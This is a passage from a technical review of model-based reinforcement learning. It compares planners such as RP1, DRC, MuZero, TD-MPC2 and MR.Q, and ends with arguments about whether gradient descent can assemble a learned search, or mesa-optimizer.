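Sommer and Schilling also prove that a perfect world model can still give misleading distances. For example, if the hidden state has two coordinates and the robot is at (0, 0), a goal A at (1, 0) looks closer than a goal B at (0, 2). If the encoder then multiplies the first coordinate by 10, and the model divides it by 10 before predicting and multiplies it by 10 afterwards, the predictions are exactly as good as before, but A is now 10 away and B is still 2 away.

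In general, any invertible matrix M turns an encoder E and a predictor h into another pair that is just as accurate:

$$E_M(s) = M\,E(s), \qquad h_M(z, a) = M\,h(M^{-1}z,\, a)$$

If goals A and B don't lie on one line through the current state, a suitable choice of M can make either one look closer than the other by an arbitrarily large factor.

The theorem shows what can happen, but the distances may still be useful in practice. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, CEM with LeWorldModel succeeded 98.7% of the time using plain distance and 88.0% using the critic. RP1 reached 100% there, and its lead was larger when the arm had to come closer to the target.

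### What RP1 costs, and where it fails

RP1 makes 1,000 times fewer predictions than CEM, but it was only 13 times faster in a test where a robot arm moved a cube. A graphics processor can evaluate many of CEM's plans at once, while RP1 has to finish each revision before starting the next. RP1 was 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one processor. The factor of 1,000 also depends on CEM's standard budget, which Sommer and Schilling did not try to reduce. Li and colleagues found that LeWorldModel needed only 30% of that budget on a two-room task.

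On the cube task with LeWorldModel and a goal 25 steps away, RP1 succeeded 92.7% of the time and CEM with the critic 80.0%. An arm that did nothing succeeded 56% of the time, so RP1 achieved about 83% of the possible improvement over that baseline and CEM about 55%.

Some of RP1's failures came from the world model, which predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper even when the grasp had missed. RP1 is vulnerable to such errors because, unlike Thinker, it trains on imagined outcomes. Sommer and Schilling ran the planner, added its experience to the training data, and retrained the world model and then the planner, as in Dyna. This raised the success rate to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, but did not completely remove the problem.

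Training RP1's weights requires no contact with the environment, but choosing which saved version to use took 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, model and goal distance. The learned competitors went through the same selection procedure. The study does not compare RP1 with a policy trained on the same critic, which would need no search. RP1 needs retraining for every new world model and goal distance, while CEM can use a new model immediately.

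## Networks that learned to plan without a built-in planner

RP1 learned how to revise a plan, but its designers wrote the loop that made the revisions. The clearest evidence that a network can develop such a loop by itself comes from DRC, a network that DeepMind researchers trained in 2019 to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Why Sokoban requires foresight

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with equal numbers of boxes and target squares. The player walks one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. In the levels most researchers use, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge.

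The player can push boxes but not pull them. Moving a box away from a wall would require standing between the box and the wall, where there is no room, so a box against the outer wall can only slide along it, and a box in a corner can never move again. If the player pushes a box against an edge that has no target, the level can no longer be finished. The player earns 10 for finishing the level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for each step. After that push, the player can still earn the points for the other three boxes, and the only sign of the mistake in the rewards is that the 10 never arrives.

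Order matters too, because a box in a corridor can cut the player off from the rest of the level. Random generation provides practically unlimited levels, so memorising solutions doesn't help. When boards can be any size, the game is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects to find a fast general method for solving it.

### The DRC network

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid, with a list of numbers for each square of the board, and updates each square from the 3-by-3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere. The main version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times, called ticks, before each move. The memory carries over to the next move, so a computation can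 continue while the player walks.

The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the current state's value. Guez and colleagues trained it with an ordinary model-free method, a policy gradient like the one in Muesli's loss. The value estimate serves as the expected return during training but is not used to choose moves. The loss has no term for predicting the next state, and the code includes no search procedure.

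The table shows the percentage of unseen levels that DRC and its rivals solved:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep image network) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a spatial layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (a relative of TreeQN) | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

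The ResNet had about 53 million weights and DRC about 2 million. The three networks with planning built into their structure did worse than the two plain image networks, though the comparison may be slightly unfair to them. I2A was earlier reported to reach about 90% with a world model trained in advance. Value iteration networks suit navigation better than box-pushing, and on a 32-by-32 navigation task they learned faster than DRC at first and finished only two points behind. DRC also performs well against systems with explicit world models. It came close to Thinker, and Bush and colleagues cite results in which it beat MuZero.

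An engineered search still found solutions that the networks missed. On a set of especially hard levels, a deeper version of DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search that used a small DRC as its policy prior solved 94% in 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues also made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept computing, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The LSTM without a spatial layout didn't improve. A network that had only learned to match positions to moves would have no obvious way to benefit from the extra steps.

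On this evidence, Guez and colleagues argued that DRC had learned to plan. They defined a planner by its behaviour, as a system that should cope with new situations, learn from little data and improve when it has more time. Meeting that definition does not show whether the network forms plans.

### Reading a plan out of the network

Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the memory of a DRC(3,3) that they had trained for 250 million steps. They trained linear probes on this memory, which only take weighted sums of a network's internal numbers and so are too simple to work out a Sokoban solution on their own. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". Its input was the 32 numbers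 that one layer stored for that square, so it had only 160 weights.

These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input barely helped, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on their own DRC. On hard levels, the box probe had an F1 score (which penalises both missed moves and false alarms) of 86%, and the player probe had 72%. The box probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

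The box probe's outputs form chains of arrows that lead from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these chains develop on levels they had designed. In one level, the network's first plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, a longer route had replaced this one. In another level, the arrows first sent two boxes to the same target, and then the route for one of them changed. Chains formed even in levels with no player, which suggests that the network uses a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets rather than a set of responses to familiar positions.

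These examples depend on the researchers' reading of the pictures, but Bush and colleagues also measured the improvement. Across 1,000 levels, they made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of what the player would later do became more accurate over those ticks.

### Changing the plan

A probe can be accurate even if the network never uses the information it reads. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited the network's memory. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding that list to the memory at a square pushes the network towards that answer. They built levels with a short route and a long route, 200 for the player's own path and 200 for a box's path. Left alone, the network took the short route. They then wrote "never" onto the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one, and counted how often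 the network solved the level the long way round:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results for the random probes had standard deviations of up to 38 points, so the box result in layer 1 is the least convincing. The layer 3 results are hard to explain unless the network acts on these plans.

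In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test on 24,000 moments from standard hard levels. Editing the box plan changed the network's action as intended 49% of the time, or 82.5% if an edit counted as successful when any of the alternative directions worked without ruining the level. Editing the player's path worked only 21% of the time, even by the looser measure. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes and to work out the player's steps from the box plan.

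### When the plans appeared

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network solved when the player stood still for five steps. The two measures rose together, and the network began to benefit reliably from the delay only once the plans were clearly readable. Many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the results of the edits.

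In the 2024 study, most of the benefit from extra computation appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew slightly on hard levels until about 200 million steps, but slowly shrank on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect this is because the network had learned when to delay without being forced to.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the network uses loops to gain time to plan. The player sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops begin in the first five steps of a level. The plan's F1 score rises by 0.96 points per step during a loop, compared with 0.60 at matching moments elsewhere. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first six steps, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. When they retrained the network with an option to stand still that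 carried a smaller penalty than moving, it used that option in place of many loops.

The delay matters because early mistakes can make a level unsolvable. Making the network stand still for six steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. On the additional levels, the network had put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it ran without the delay. Ordinary reward was therefore enough to teach the network both to improve a plan over time and to take that time despite the penalty in reward.

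### What serves as model, evaluator and selection

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights of a DRC(3,3) to explain this. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means something like "a box on this square will go right". Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

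To test the labels, the researchers erased the information channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The nearest thing to a world model is a set of small filters that extend a chain. If the "right" channel is active on one square, a filter activates it on the next square to the right, where the push would take the box. Other filters turn a corner by passing the activation to a channel for a different direction. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop a chain from running through them. The filters encode where a push leads and which pushes are impossible, which Taufeeque and colleagues call part of a transition model. They don't claim that the network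 predicts whole boards.

One group of filters works forward from the boxes and another works backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues had already noticed that several chains grew at once, from both ends, and compared this to bidirectional search, which looks for a route from the start and the goal at the same time. If each chain grows by one square per round, a single chain needs 12 rounds to complete a 12-square route, and two that meet in the middle need six.

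Activation strength serves as the evaluator. Targets feed positive numbers into a chain, obstacles feed in negative ones, and the same filters carry both along the chain. If a chain runs into a dead end, the network in effect backtracks, as the negative numbers travel back and erase the chain square by square, which leaves room for another route.

Where chains compete, channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and soon only the strongest stays active. In a simplified example, "down" starts with a strength of 0.6 and "right" with 0.5. On each round, the network doubles each number, subtracts the other, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The pair becomes 0.7 and 0.4, then 1.0 and 0.1, then 1 and 0. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and saw both start at similar strengths before one took over. When they removed the connections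 between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

This evaluator doesn't score plans by the reward the network was trained on. Each step lowers that reward by 0.1, so a longer route should score lower, but the strength of a chain doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The trained value output doesn't appear to be the evaluator either. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would mean it is computed from finished plans.

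Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence for the mechanism is strong, because the weights fit the description and the researchers found the same kinds of channels and filters in four other networks trained from different random starts. The claim about objectives depends on interpreting the activations as a value function, and the researchers say only that the activations are similar to one.

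### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network without the search, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

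The network stores separate numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured the effect on the network's choice of first move. They focused on the square where the player's piece would land on the third move, counting both sides' moves. In one of the later layers, replacing that square's numbers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role, the most damaging replacement was equivalent to a cut to only about 37%. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

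Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it considers several and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in the choice of move.

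Unlike DRC, which learned only from its own games and their rewards, Leela learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run, much as MuZero's policy learns from visit counts. Leela shows that a network can learn some look-ahead this way, but it doesn't show that look-ahead would develop from rewards alone.

### What DRC's designers supplied

DRC still had a lot of help, probably most of all from its spatial layout. In Sokoban, a push moves a box one square, and this rule is the same anywhere on the board. A small filter shared across all squares already has the right form for that rule, so training only had to find the filter's weights. The LSTM without this layout solved 74% of levels and gained nothing from extra computation. But the layout can't be the whole explanation, because value iteration networks have it too and solved only 56%.

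Repetition mattered less than the network's name, Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), suggests. A version with nine different layers and no repeats learned more slowly at first but eventually performed about as well as DRC(3,3), while a single layer repeated nine times did worse. All of these versions kept a memory from move to move. Guez and colleagues point out that a ResNet has no such memory, so it can't store a half-finished plan between moves.

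The designers also supplied 900,000 training levels. A network trained on only 1,000 solved fewer levels, even among those it had trained on. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large set contains enough easy levels to help the network learn to solve the hard ones. The reward for each box placed on a target probably helped similarly, because a network that could not yet finish a level could still learn to move boxes to targets.

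### Whether to call it planning

DRC meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them and act on them. The evidence is strongest for acting on plans and weakest for evaluating them, because their study relies on hand-made levels and visual inspection to show evaluation.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had applied a stricter standard, distinguishing having a plan from searching, which requires generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC did not search, because they found no signal for the value of a plan and no sign of two plans held at the same time. The time the network needed for a level also did not match the amount of work that A\*, a standard search algorithm, did on it. In 2025 they resolved much of this doubt by finding competing routes active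 together and the connections that choose between them. However, the choice depends largely on which route connects first, whereas an engineered planner would compare predicted returns.

The procedure also has limits that a general search would not. In 2024, the researchers adapted DRC to boards larger than those it had trained on. It solved simple zigzag mazes up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however much extra time it had. The 2025 study suggests that training had set the strength of the chain-extending filters for small boards. When the researchers multiplied that strength by 1.4, the network could keep longer chains stable and solved a 40-by-40 level, so the planning method was probably sound at that size.

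Bush and colleagues found signs of similar plans in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, and preliminary signs in a DRC that played Mini Pacman. Both games take place on small grids with simple local rules. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

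## What joining the parts required in each system, and what it gained

DRC learned its planning loop from an ordinary model-free loss. In the other systems, engineers had to find and fix faults in how the parts worked together. The last column of the table gives the clearest measurement for each system, but the baselines differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Learned parts | Trained together or apart | Written by designers | What failed at the join | Repair | Measured gain |
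|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna, MBPO | World model and value function; in MBPO also a policy | Same run, separate losses | The loop that trains on predicted moves, and the rollout length | MBPO's reward predictions stayed near zero, which ruined the critic | Normalised targets, and predicting the next state directly | Dyna needed 62,000 real steps where Q-learning needed 531,000; repaired MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks it had failed |
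| MuZero | World model, value function, policy | Together, one loss | Tree search and the training targets | Values and predictions were unreliable for moves the policy rarely makes | The policy prior, which keeps the search near the policy | Search raised the median score on eight tasks from 46.7% to 100%; 90.3% with search in training only |
| Dreamer | World model, value function, policy | Same run, separate losses; Dreamer 4 in stages | Rollout length, λ-return, order of training | No single encoder penalty suited every kind of scene; large returns swamped the exploration bonus | KL balancing, free bits, rescaled returns | The first Dreamer averaged 823 points; PlaNet, which searched the same world model without a value function, averaged 332 |
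| TD-MPC2 | World model, value function, policy prior | Together, except the policy prior | Three-step search | The value function overrated actions that the planner never tried | A loss that pulls the policy towards the planner's actions | In BMPC, a descendant, search at play doubled the HumanoidBench score and changed little on two other benchmarks |
| Planners on frozen world models | Encoder and predictor | Before any task, then frozen | Sampling search and distance to the goal | Distances ignored walls; the search exploited model errors | Distances trained as values; several models averaged | Trained distances raised success from 55% to 71% on one task with a wall |
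| RP1 | World model, critic, rule for revising plans | Apart, mostly in sequence | Eight revisions per plan, plan length, gradient input | The planner relied on grasps that the model wrongly predicted | Retraining the model on the planner's own experience | 94% success on the longer two-room task with PLDM; the best rival reached 53% |
| DRC | The whole loop | Together, one model-free loss | Memory laid out like the board, small shared filters, three ticks per move | Routes broke up on boards larger than those in training | Researchers strengthened the route-extending filters by hand | 80% of levels after 20 million steps, against 14% for a ResNet; 99% against 96% after a billion |

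### Demands that joint training did not remove

Every learned part is reliable only near its training data, and a planner tends to search outside that data. Joint training doesn't solve this problem, because a shared loss makes the parts agree only on the states it covers. MuZero's parts share a loss, yet its value function misled breadth-first search. TD-MPC2 trains its value function alongside its world model, but the value function learns the value of the policy's actions, while the planner collects the data. D-TSN came closest to solving this problem by training all its parts on the states its own search reached.

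*Beyond Policy Alignment* goes further than Lin and colleagues' repair for TD-MPC2 by adding another imitation loss after a warm-up period. The weight of this loss depends on the episode's return.

Scale causes trouble wherever one loss or score adds up unlike quantities, however the parts are trained. MBPO's scale problem arose entirely inside its world model, where a single loss covered both state and reward. A planner that scores plans by a single distance avoids the problem, because multiplying every distance by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Scale also matters in RP1, whose network takes the critic's estimate and its gradient as inputs. Both inputs change in size and structure with the world model's hidden states, so Sommer and Schilling train a new planner for each world model, with the same settings.

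Nearly every system that optimises against a learned prediction limits how far its planner may stray. MuZero uses its prior, Dreamer 4 penalises leaving the cloned policy, and RP1 clips each action to within 2.5 standard deviations of the recorded ones. The original Dyna needed no limit because it replayed only moves that had really happened. DRC also has no separate limit, probably because it trains on real rewards and so loses points when it bases a plan on a false prediction.

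Rollout length limits MBPO. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain one way long rollouts spoil the training data. Many systems use an ensemble and pick one of its networks at random for each step. The predictions then vary both because the world is random and because the networks disagree, but only the world's randomness belongs in the data. Suppose an object drifts at random with a variance of 1 per step, and disagreement among the networks adds another 1. After nine steps the object's position should have a standard deviation of 3, but the rollouts give 4.2.

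Infoprop estimates the disagreement within its ensemble of models, removes it from each prediction, and ends the rollout when too much uncertainty has built up. In the reported experiments, it produced longer rollouts and the best results among Dyna-style methods on common simulated-robot tasks. It assumes that the ensemble is right on average, so, like the other defences based on disagreement, it can miss errors that its models share.

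### Demands that came from training the parts apart

All the parts have to use the same hidden states. With a shared loss, the encoder and the other parts change together. If they are trained separately, a later change to the encoder can silently alter what the other parts receive. In the corridor, if a retrained encoder gave square 4 the code that used to stand for square 2, the old value table would return 0.81 for a state whose value is 1.

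Freezing the encoder prevents this, but it also prevents any correction to the encoder. When Sommer and Schilling retrained RP1's world model on the planner's own experience, they used an equal mix of new episodes and old recordings. They let the encoder change, but added a loss that kept its outputs close to their previous values, and they still retrained the planner afterward. A second round of this raised success on the validation tasks from 83% to 90% with PLDM, but made no real difference with LeWorldModel.

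Training in stages also forces engineers to choose an order. In RP1, the world model must be trained before the critic, which learns from its hidden states, and the critic before the planner. The choice can also affect performance. In Destrade and colleagues' experiments, training the encoder on values and fitting the predictor afterwards worked better than training both at once. Joint training avoids this choice, but it often needs gradient stops, which hold a target fixed so that training can't reduce the error by moving the target.

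### MR.Q: learning a model without planning with it

Most of the gains in the table combine the benefit of learning a world model with the benefit of planning with it. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by building MR.Q, an agent that learns a model but chooses actions with its policy alone, without planning. One network encodes the observation as a hidden state, and another combines that state with an action. A single linear layer then predicts the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode ends, and training unrolls these predictions over five steps. The policy and value function take the resulting features as input and are trained on their own losses, whose gradients do not reach the encoder.

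Fujimoto and colleagues motivate the design with a proof about the simplest case, in which values are a weighted sum of fixed features. In that case, bootstrapping and rolling out a linear model fitted to the same data converge to the same estimates. The two methods also agree in the corridor, where bootstrapping and rolling a correct model forward from square 1 under "always right" both give 0.729. The proof concerns the value of a given policy, so it doesn't rule out a gain from using the model to find better actions.

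The experiments used one group of settings on 118 tasks. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the score of TD3 (an older model-free agent) for Gym, out of 1,000 for the DeepMind Control Suite, and as a percentage of the human level for Atari. The third column is an estimate that subtracts the average drop in score when an ablation removed the model-learning objectives.

| Benchmark | MR.Q | MR.Q without model learning | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | Specialised model-free agent |
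|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 5 tasks | 146% | about 90% | 76% | 104% | 157% (TD7) |
| Control Suite, body readings, 28 tasks | 835 | about 645 | 530 | 783 | 566 (TD7) |
| Control Suite, camera images, 28 tasks | 602 | about 530 | 463 | 492 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| Atari, 57 games | 254% | about 176% | 374% | not applicable | 108% (Rainbow) |

MR.Q beat TD-MPC2 on average on all three robot benchmarks, but the results varied widely by task. With body readings as input, MR.Q scored 877 to TD-MPC2's 407 on making a dog trot, but only 251 to 425 on hopping. DreamerV3 clearly beat MR.Q on Atari, with a network 40 times the size. Fujimoto and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 on the robot tasks themselves, using the recommended settings. For DreamerV3 on Gym, they used the settings its designers recommended for the Control Suite, which may have lowered its scores.

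Removing the model-learning objectives lowered MR.Q's scores on all four benchmarks, so learning a model helped even though the agent never used it to look ahead. But the reduced version would still have beaten DreamerV3 on all three robot benchmarks, and TD-MPC2 on the camera tasks. Some of MR.Q's lead therefore comes from the way it learns values. For example, replacing its three-step value targets with one-step targets lowered its scores by 33 percentage points on Gym and 70 on Atari.

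MR.Q also needed some of the same techniques as the planners. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets for the next hidden state. When Fujimoto and colleagues let training change those targets directly, the score for the trotting dog fell from 877 to 12. The same variant also included the next action in the target, but that change alone hurt performance much less. Training the reward predictions with a plain squared error instead of probabilities over bins helped slightly on Gym but lowered the score by 79 points on Atari, where rewards vary much more between games. So the need for gradient stops and compatible scales comes from learning a model, and would arise without a planner.

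### What happened when researchers added planning

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the complementary test by adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removing it from TD-MPC2. The two systems have similar structures, and their models had similar errors over the three steps of the search. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the Control Suite tasks and consistently made MR.Q worse.

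A search can fail even with a perfect model and perfect values. Suppose that at each step one of ten actions moves an agent along a chain towards a reward and the other nine trap it for good. A planner that samples 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of including the only one that avoids the trap. With sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. An agent that took the action with the highest value at each step would succeed every time. Real planners are less exposed to this problem (TD-MPC2, for example, takes some of its sequences from a policy), but it helps explain why their searches are so short.

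The example doesn't explain why the same short search helped one system and harmed the other. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch that Lin and colleagues found in TD-MPC2. They found that the value function can overestimate the value of the planner's behaviour as well as the policy's.

Their remedy is to train several value functions and use the lowest estimate. For a familiar action, three estimates might be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so taking the lowest changes little. For an unfamiliar one, they might be 0.4, 1.0 and 1.9, and taking the lowest keeps the planner from favoring that action. MR.Q already used the lower of two estimates in its training targets, which evidently wasn't enough. Chang and colleagues report that the repaired system, MRS.Q, improved on leading model-free and model-based agents across more than 50 tasks. MR.Q's success without planning therefore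 doesn't rule out a benefit from planning.

A larger comparison favours the agent that doesn't plan, but the reason for its advantage is less clear. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MR.Q on many tasks at once and compared it with Newt, a recent system that combines a shared world model with planning. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks and learned faster in wall-clock time. They conclude that the representation matters more than planning.

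However, they also tested TD3, which has no encoder, learned model or planner, and it matched or beat Newt in all four groups where they tried it. MR.Q did better than TD3 in three of those four, so its representation helped. But TD3 did at least as well as Newt without that representation, so the comparison with Newt can't show that representation explains MR.Q's lead over planners. A small experiment on two robot tasks isolates the representation better. Adding model-learning objectives to PPO, a standard model-free method, improved it at all four network sizes.

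### Faster learning or a higher final score

These comparisons mostly measure how quickly agents learn. Fujimoto and colleagues stopped after 1 million steps on Gym, 500,000 on the Control Suite and 2.5 million on Atari, when many agents were still improving. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used 10 million steps for their main tests, while earlier work on the same tasks typically used 100 million. MR.Q kept its lead in runs of up to 50 million steps, but longer runs remain untested.

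Other systems suggest that the advantage of a learned model or planning loop often shrinks as data accumulates. DRC's lead over the ResNet fell from 66 points to 3 during training. In Atari, MuZero Reanalyze scored 70% more than the best model-free agent at 200 million frames. At billions of frames, MuZero's lead over R2D2 was only 6%, though R2D2 trained on nearly twice as many frames. Even the gain at 200 million frames may not require deep search, since Muesli matched an updated MuZero Reanalyze by looking one step ahead.

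Go is the main exception, because longer searches kept making MuZero stronger there even after training had ended. HumanoidBench may be another, though longer training might have given its weak policies the same gains as the search did.

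## What the engineered systems imply for gradient descent on its own

DRC shows that gradient descent can build a planning loop that nobody programmed, in one kind of puzzle and with a network whose layout suited that puzzle. Whether it would do so elsewhere depends on how hard the parts are to assemble in small steps. The engineered systems, whose designers assembled the same parts by hand, give mixed evidence on this.

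### The argument against unaided assembly

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. A search pays only when all its parts are present: something to propose actions, a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism.
2. Engineers who had all the parts still had to adjust them before they worked together.
3. Gradient descent follows only changes that reduce the loss now.
4. So a network trained without a planner will rarely come to search.

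Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem as reachability. A method that improves an algorithm in small steps can miss an excellent one if worse ones surround it. To reach a search algorithm, it needs a path along which performance rises nearly all the way, and they suspect that much of the algorithm may have to exist before it improves performance at all.

The claim that search needs all its parts could mean that a partly built search barely helps the network, or that it makes the network worse. Suppose the benefit of search is the product of the quality of its model, its evaluator and its selection mechanism, each rated from 0 to 1. If all three are at 0.1, the benefit is 0.001, and raising one of them by 0.1 adds another 0.001. If all three are at 0.8, the same improvement adds 0.064, or 64 times as much. Progress is very slow at first, but each improvement helps, so enough training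 would produce a working search. Gradient descent gets stuck only if a partly built search makes the network worse.

The closest thing to a measurement of such a gap comes from the two changes that repaired MBPO, which restored strong performance only in combination. However, normalising the targets brought modest gains on its own in Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's tests, so a learner that improved in small steps could have made that change first and the other one afterwards. The comparison is also indirect, because both changes concerned what the world model was trained to predict, which engineers choose and gradient descent cannot alter.

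Other results look more like a dip. Adding a planner to MR.Q made it consistently worse, and MuZero's performance collapsed when breadth-first search replaced its own search. In both cases a working policy did better alone than with the search attached. But engineers switch a planner on all at once, while a network can give an internal search a tiny influence over its choices and increase that influence only as the search improves. That avoids the dip, but a search with almost no influence also gets almost no training, because changing it barely affects the loss.

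The engineers' adjustments may be a poor guide to what a single network would need. Many of them addressed problems caused by bootstrapping or by training components on different data. TD-MPC2's value function overestimated some actions because it was trained on actions the planner had chosen. Gradient stops and free bits keep a network from making its own prediction targets trivial. A network trained on a single model-free loss has no internal prediction targets, so this problem doesn't arise. The strength of a route inside DRC, for instance, has no training target.

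A shared loss doesn't remove every mismatch, though. If a network's internal evaluator underrates some kind of route, the network never takes it, so the reward never corrects the mistake. Dyna-Q missed the new shortcut this way. DRC's route-extending filters were also too weak for boards larger than those it trained on. This objection therefore weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it.

Gradient descent can also pass through slightly worse networks, because it estimates each step from a random sample of data, and reinforcement learning adds random exploration. Hubinger and colleagues say that performance has to rise only approximately along the path to a learned search, and that training's ability to escape local optima is probably critical. They also expect larger networks to reach more algorithms. None of the systems described so far shows how large a drop in performance training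 can get through on the way to a search.

### The argument that search can grow by degrees

The optimistic argument denies that there is a gap to cross:

1. Each part of a search is useful before the others exist.
2. A shallow search already does better than none.
3. The loop that joins the parts is simple.
4. Networks trained on Sokoban did assemble one.
5. So gradient descent can reach a search by small steps, at least on tasks that reward it.

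*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares learned search to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who probably relies on habits formed by years of slower calculation rather than running through a tree of moves. It predicts that networks will likewise mix heuristics with fragments of search, and that this mix will improve gradually as models become more powerful. On this view, networks would not start to search at any particular moment, and it would be a mistake to look for a clean copy of Monte Carlo tree search in them.

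There is fairly good evidence that the separate parts are useful. A policy is useful alone, and the same post points out that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played above the level of the best humans without its tree search. Removing the model-learning objectives hurt MR.Q's performance even though it never planned. But a network can use a world model as a source of features without being able to query it. To search, it has to predict what would follow from an action it isn't about to take, then pass that prediction to an evaluator. Learning predictions that improve its features doesn't guarantee that it can do this.

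MuZero's policies trained with search trees only two moves deep were reasonable even in Sokoban and Go, which suggests that shallow search is useful. But those small trees already had a learned model, a value function and a prior. They show that a search can deepen gradually once it exists, which leaves open how gradient descent would build the first one-move search.

How simple the search loop is depends on where it has to be written. MuZero's selection rule is one short formula. Hubinger and colleagues add that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a search can be a very short description of a complicated policy. A list of every turn in one long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if training contained only one maze.

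An algorithm that is short as a program can be long as a neural network. A program can repeat a step by calling the same function again, but a feed-forward network, which passes its input through each layer once, needs a separate copy of the step in each layer that uses it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that a network that can fit only one step of tree search into each layer would probably do worse than one that filled its layers with heuristics.

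The post draws testable predictions from this. One is about the knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The post predicts that networks trained on small knapsack problems will use heuristics that resemble parts of the standard step-by-step solution, rather than rediscover that solution. A reader replied that a network with enough layers for the problem's size would probably learn the standard solution.

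Another reader cited transformers that learn from examples in their input. In one experiment, a 12-layer transformer closely matched a small network trained by gradient descent for 5,000 steps on the same examples. This suggests that training can fit something like a long iterative procedure into a fixed number of layers, although those defending the post found the evidence from such studies inconclusive.

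The Sokoban result is the best evidence for the optimistic argument. It recurred from several random starts, so luck doesn't explain it, and the plans became readable gradually. But DRC's structure suited the game before training, so we can infer little from the result about a network without that advantage.

### Which agents must contain a world model

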